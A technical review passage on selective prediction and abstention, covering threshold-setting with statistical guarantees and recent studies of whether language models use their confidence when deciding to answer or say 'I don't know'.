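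According to Rabanser's thesis, monotone recalibration cannot reduce the gap. This is true of a strictly increasing change to the confidence score, but not of temperature scaling with three or more classes, as the example above shows. Someone with a coverage or error target should therefore judge a calibration method by the risk–coverage curve on new data rather than by the fall in calibration error.

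As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues suggest training the network to find flat minima, where small changes to its weights barely change the training loss. According to *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, this significantly lowers confidence in wrong predictions while maintaining it in correct ones.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Setting a threshold to meet a coverage target requires no labels, because coverage doesn't depend on the true classes. The user scores a sample of new cases and sets the threshold so that the required share falls below it. With 2,000 cases, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95 percent probability that sample coverage is within about 3 percentage points of true coverage at every threshold simultaneously. A threshold that accepts 54 percent of the sample therefore has a true coverage of at least 50 percent, at the same confidence level.

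An error target needs labelled cases that neither the classifier nor the score has used. Picking the threshold with the most coverage among those that meet the target on this sample is too optimistic, since the search favours thresholds that look good by luck. Franc and colleagues credit Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with a method that gives a guarantee. A simple version for error rates works as follows:

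1. Choose K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each one, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true error rate, with a failure probability of δ/K.
3. Use the threshold with the most coverage whose limit is within the target. If none qualifies, abstain on everything.

All K limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the limit for the chosen threshold holds as well.

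Suppose the target error rate is 5 percent, with 2,000 labelled cases, ten candidates and δ = 0.05. The table shows three of the candidates.

| Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Within target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 75 | 5.0% | Above 5% | No |
| 1,200 | 42 | 3.5% | 5.1% | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 4.7% | Yes |

If no other candidate with more coverage qualifies, the guarantee reduces coverage from 75 to 50 percent. More labelled cases would bring the limits closer to the observed rates and recover some of the lost coverage.

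Guarantees are harder to obtain when rare errors cause very large losses. In the screening programme, a single loss can be as high as 9. With 1,000 accepted cases and the same ten candidates, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the losses, adds an allowance of 0.46 to the observed average, which is more than the target of 0.25. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 would take about 86,000 accepted cases, although a bound that also used the variance of the losses could require fewer.

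The guarantee covers only the average error rate over all accepted cases from the same population. The error rate in a subgroup may be far above the target, and Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier evidence that abstention can widen disparities between groups. The guarantee may also fail when the population changes. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with corrupted photographs and with tissue images from a different hospital, the gap to the ideal grew, which means abstaining became less effective at removing errors.

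## Language models that may decline to answer

A language model that may reply "I don't know" is a classifier with a reject option. Its classes are the possible answers, which are too many to list, but deciding whether to answer requires only the probability that the model's proposed answer is correct.

Most tests of language models give no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

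### When answering pays

If the proposed answer is correct with probability q, the expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when q is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering with q = 0.8 gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and answering with q = 0.7 loses 0.2. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at 2/3. Setting t = 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

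Multiplying every score by 1 − t changes no decision. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining still earns 0. Measured as losses from the best possible score, these are 0, 1 and 1 − t, so the rule is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. All average scores quoted below use this scale, on which

average score = share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t).

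Silence scores 0, so a model that answers at all needs an accuracy above t to justify it.

### How many examples a threshold demands

A high threshold also makes learning harder. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) calculates how much harder for yes-or-no questions whose answers follow a fixed rule without noise. The paper is purely mathematical and includes no tests on language models.

On the original scale, abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores K = 1/(1 − t) points less, which is 4 at t = 0.75 and 10 at t = 0.9. To come equally close to a perfect score, a learner that always answers needs about K times as many examples as it would under right-or-wrong marking. Jiang proves that abstaining does not help for t up to 0.5. Above that, it can reduce the expected shortfall by a factor of at most K/2, and the actual reduction depends on the kind of rule.

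Suppose the question is whether a certain bridge existed in year x. A learner that has seen "no" for 1815 and "yes" for 1830 can abstain on the years between and answer the rest safely. The gap shrinks as examples accumulate, and the number of examples needed barely depends on the penalty. Now suppose the question is whether a certain person held office in year x, and every example so far has been "no". A short term of office could lie between any two of those years, so the learner would have to abstain on almost every year to be safe. It does better to answer "no" and accept some errors, but the number of examples it needs then grows in proportion to K, so raising t from 0.75 to 0.9 takes about 2.5 times as many.

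### Wrong confidence and unused confidence

A model can lose points in two ways. Its confidence may be wrong, or it may not act on its confidence. Write λ for the penalty t/(1 − t), instead of the abstention cost it stood for earlier. If the confidence c is the true probability of being correct, then answering when c is below t, or abstaining when c is above it, has an expected loss on the original scale of

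(1 + λ) |c − t|.

This is the excess-risk identity for a single case, with 1 + λ in place of F + M. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a model that answers when its confidence is 0.7 loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 points on average.

The formula assumes that the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. If answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right only 40 percent of the time, the actual loss averages 5 points. If they are right 95 percent of the time, answering gains half a point on average and is the correct decision.

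*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) used this formula to test ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard set of questions from many disciplines, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each prompt asked for a numerical confidence and stated a penalty from 0.1 to 100, which corresponds to a threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. The models' abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty, and their stated confidence didn't change either. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

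Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows results for four of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Regret is |c − t| when a decision contradicts the stated confidence, and zero otherwise.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Regret | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
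|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The difference between the last two columns is the regret from ignoring the stated confidence. It accounts for almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss. Qwen3-Next-Think has the lowest regret of all ten models, but it still scores −0.369 when the program decides whether to answer. That is far worse than never answering, so its stated confidence must be much too high. A model whose stated confidence was always 100% would have no regret by this measure, however often it was wrong.

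None of the ten models scored above 0 on HLE at these penalties, even when the program decided whether to answer. Three did on GPQA Diamond, by at most 0.007. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their uncertainty but fail to use it. That is too generous for HLE, where every model's calibration error was at least 0.47. Their prompts also told the models to give their "best answer", which may have discouraged abstention.

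### Does confidence drive abstention?

In March 2026, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence influences whether a model answers, though the January results might suggest otherwise. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, rewritten as multiple choice with four options, and recorded the calibrated probability of each model's chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

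GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69 percent, up from 64 percent when it had to answer every question. The confidence recorded beforehand predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-R² = 0.11).

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted multiples of it while the model processed 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

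This shows that the chosen direction in the model's activations controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the model's estimate of being correct controls it. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. Since the model picks the most probable option, that gap already determines whether it abstains. Their estimate that confidence mediated 67 percent of the effect has the same weakness, because they measured the change in confidence by the change in this gap.

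In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but its choices did not match its confidence. When its calibrated confidence was 80 percent, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46 percent. The prompt described abstaining as asking an oracle for advice, which may have made it more attractive than a plain "I don't know". Under the same prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold passed 80 percent, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

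### Stating a threshold in the prompt

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) studies that sensitivity to wording. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. The prompts used the rule as restated in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), where a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Each score is t higher than on the scale used here, so the best decisions are the same.

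At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of the questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and 40 percent for one version, a model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence.

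Moon also removed the need for estimation by giving each model its own earlier answer and the probability that the answer was correct, then asking whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the failure to follow the threshold. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

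The strongest models may respond better to the threshold t. According to Moon, four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as t rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

In the plug-in approach, the model always proposes an answer, and a separate program shows it only if a calibrated score is above t. One common score is P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the proposed answer is correct. Raising t can't increase the share of questions answered, regardless of the score's quality.

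Moon compared this route, using P(True) recalibrated by isotonic regression, with asking the models to decide under the "I abstain" line.

| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Answered, program decides | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The program was clearly better at t = 0.5, where the models declined many questions they could have answered. At t = 0.75 the difference was within the noise. These figures favour the program because Moon fitted the recalibration to labelled questions from the same datasets as the test. When the recalibration was fitted to TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, the program answered 29 percent of questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by answering none. The "I abstain" line did better there, mainly because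 it makes the models answer so few questions.

Using a score that ranks answers better can improve results more than recalibration alone. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared several methods using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained a separate selector on 8,000 question–answer pairs to predict whether an answer was correct, then calibrated its output on another 500 questions. The table averages the results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

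| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Raw P(True) | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Calibrated selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Calibrating P(True) did not change its ranking of answers, but it still turned a loss into a gain on TriviaQA because the threshold is fixed. The selector ranked answers better, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one with probability 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). Refitting P(True) with the selector's training labels did not improve the ranking in this way, so the improvement came from what the selector had learned about questions and answers, which let it separate cases that P(True) had grouped together.

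Terven and colleagues fitted everything to TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector did better than calibrated P(True) but worse than declining every question. Their automatic marking rejected some valid answers, and a partial check by hand raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector is better or worse than always declining.

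### Training the model to decide

A model might also learn to apply the threshold itself. Terven and colleagues trained models with four kinds of reinforcement learning, using rewards based on the same scoring rule and thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. This removed most of the loss from over-answering. The four methods' average TriviaQA scores ranged from −0.027 to 0.009, compared with −0.141 for the untrained model, but calibrated P(True) scored higher, at 0.024. Results varied so much between training runs that the planned comparisons among the four methods were inconclusive.

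The trained models also responded weakly to the threshold. In the best variant, raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2 percentage points. Terven and colleagues identify one possible cause in the training method, which samples eight responses to a question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison contains no information about the threshold.

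Moon instead fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17 percent of questions, fewer than the 31 percent it answered at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Training on four thresholds corrected this, but at 0.75 the model still did no better than declining every question would have, and a request to keep replies short made it answer 93 percent of questions. The same fine-tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than declining every question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, though Moon tried only one run. The OLMo failures therefore don't show that such training can't work.

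For now, the studies support using the plug-in route when labelled questions resemble the ones users will ask. It requires an extra scoring step for each answer, and for OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75 it needed somewhere between 100 and 200 labelled questions to score better than declining every question. Asking the model to decide whether to answer requires no labels and sometimes works. In Moon's study, one 32-billion-parameter model scored about 0.08 at a threshold of 0.75 from the prompt alone. But checking whether this works for a given model and prompt requires labelled questions, which can also be used to calibrate a score.
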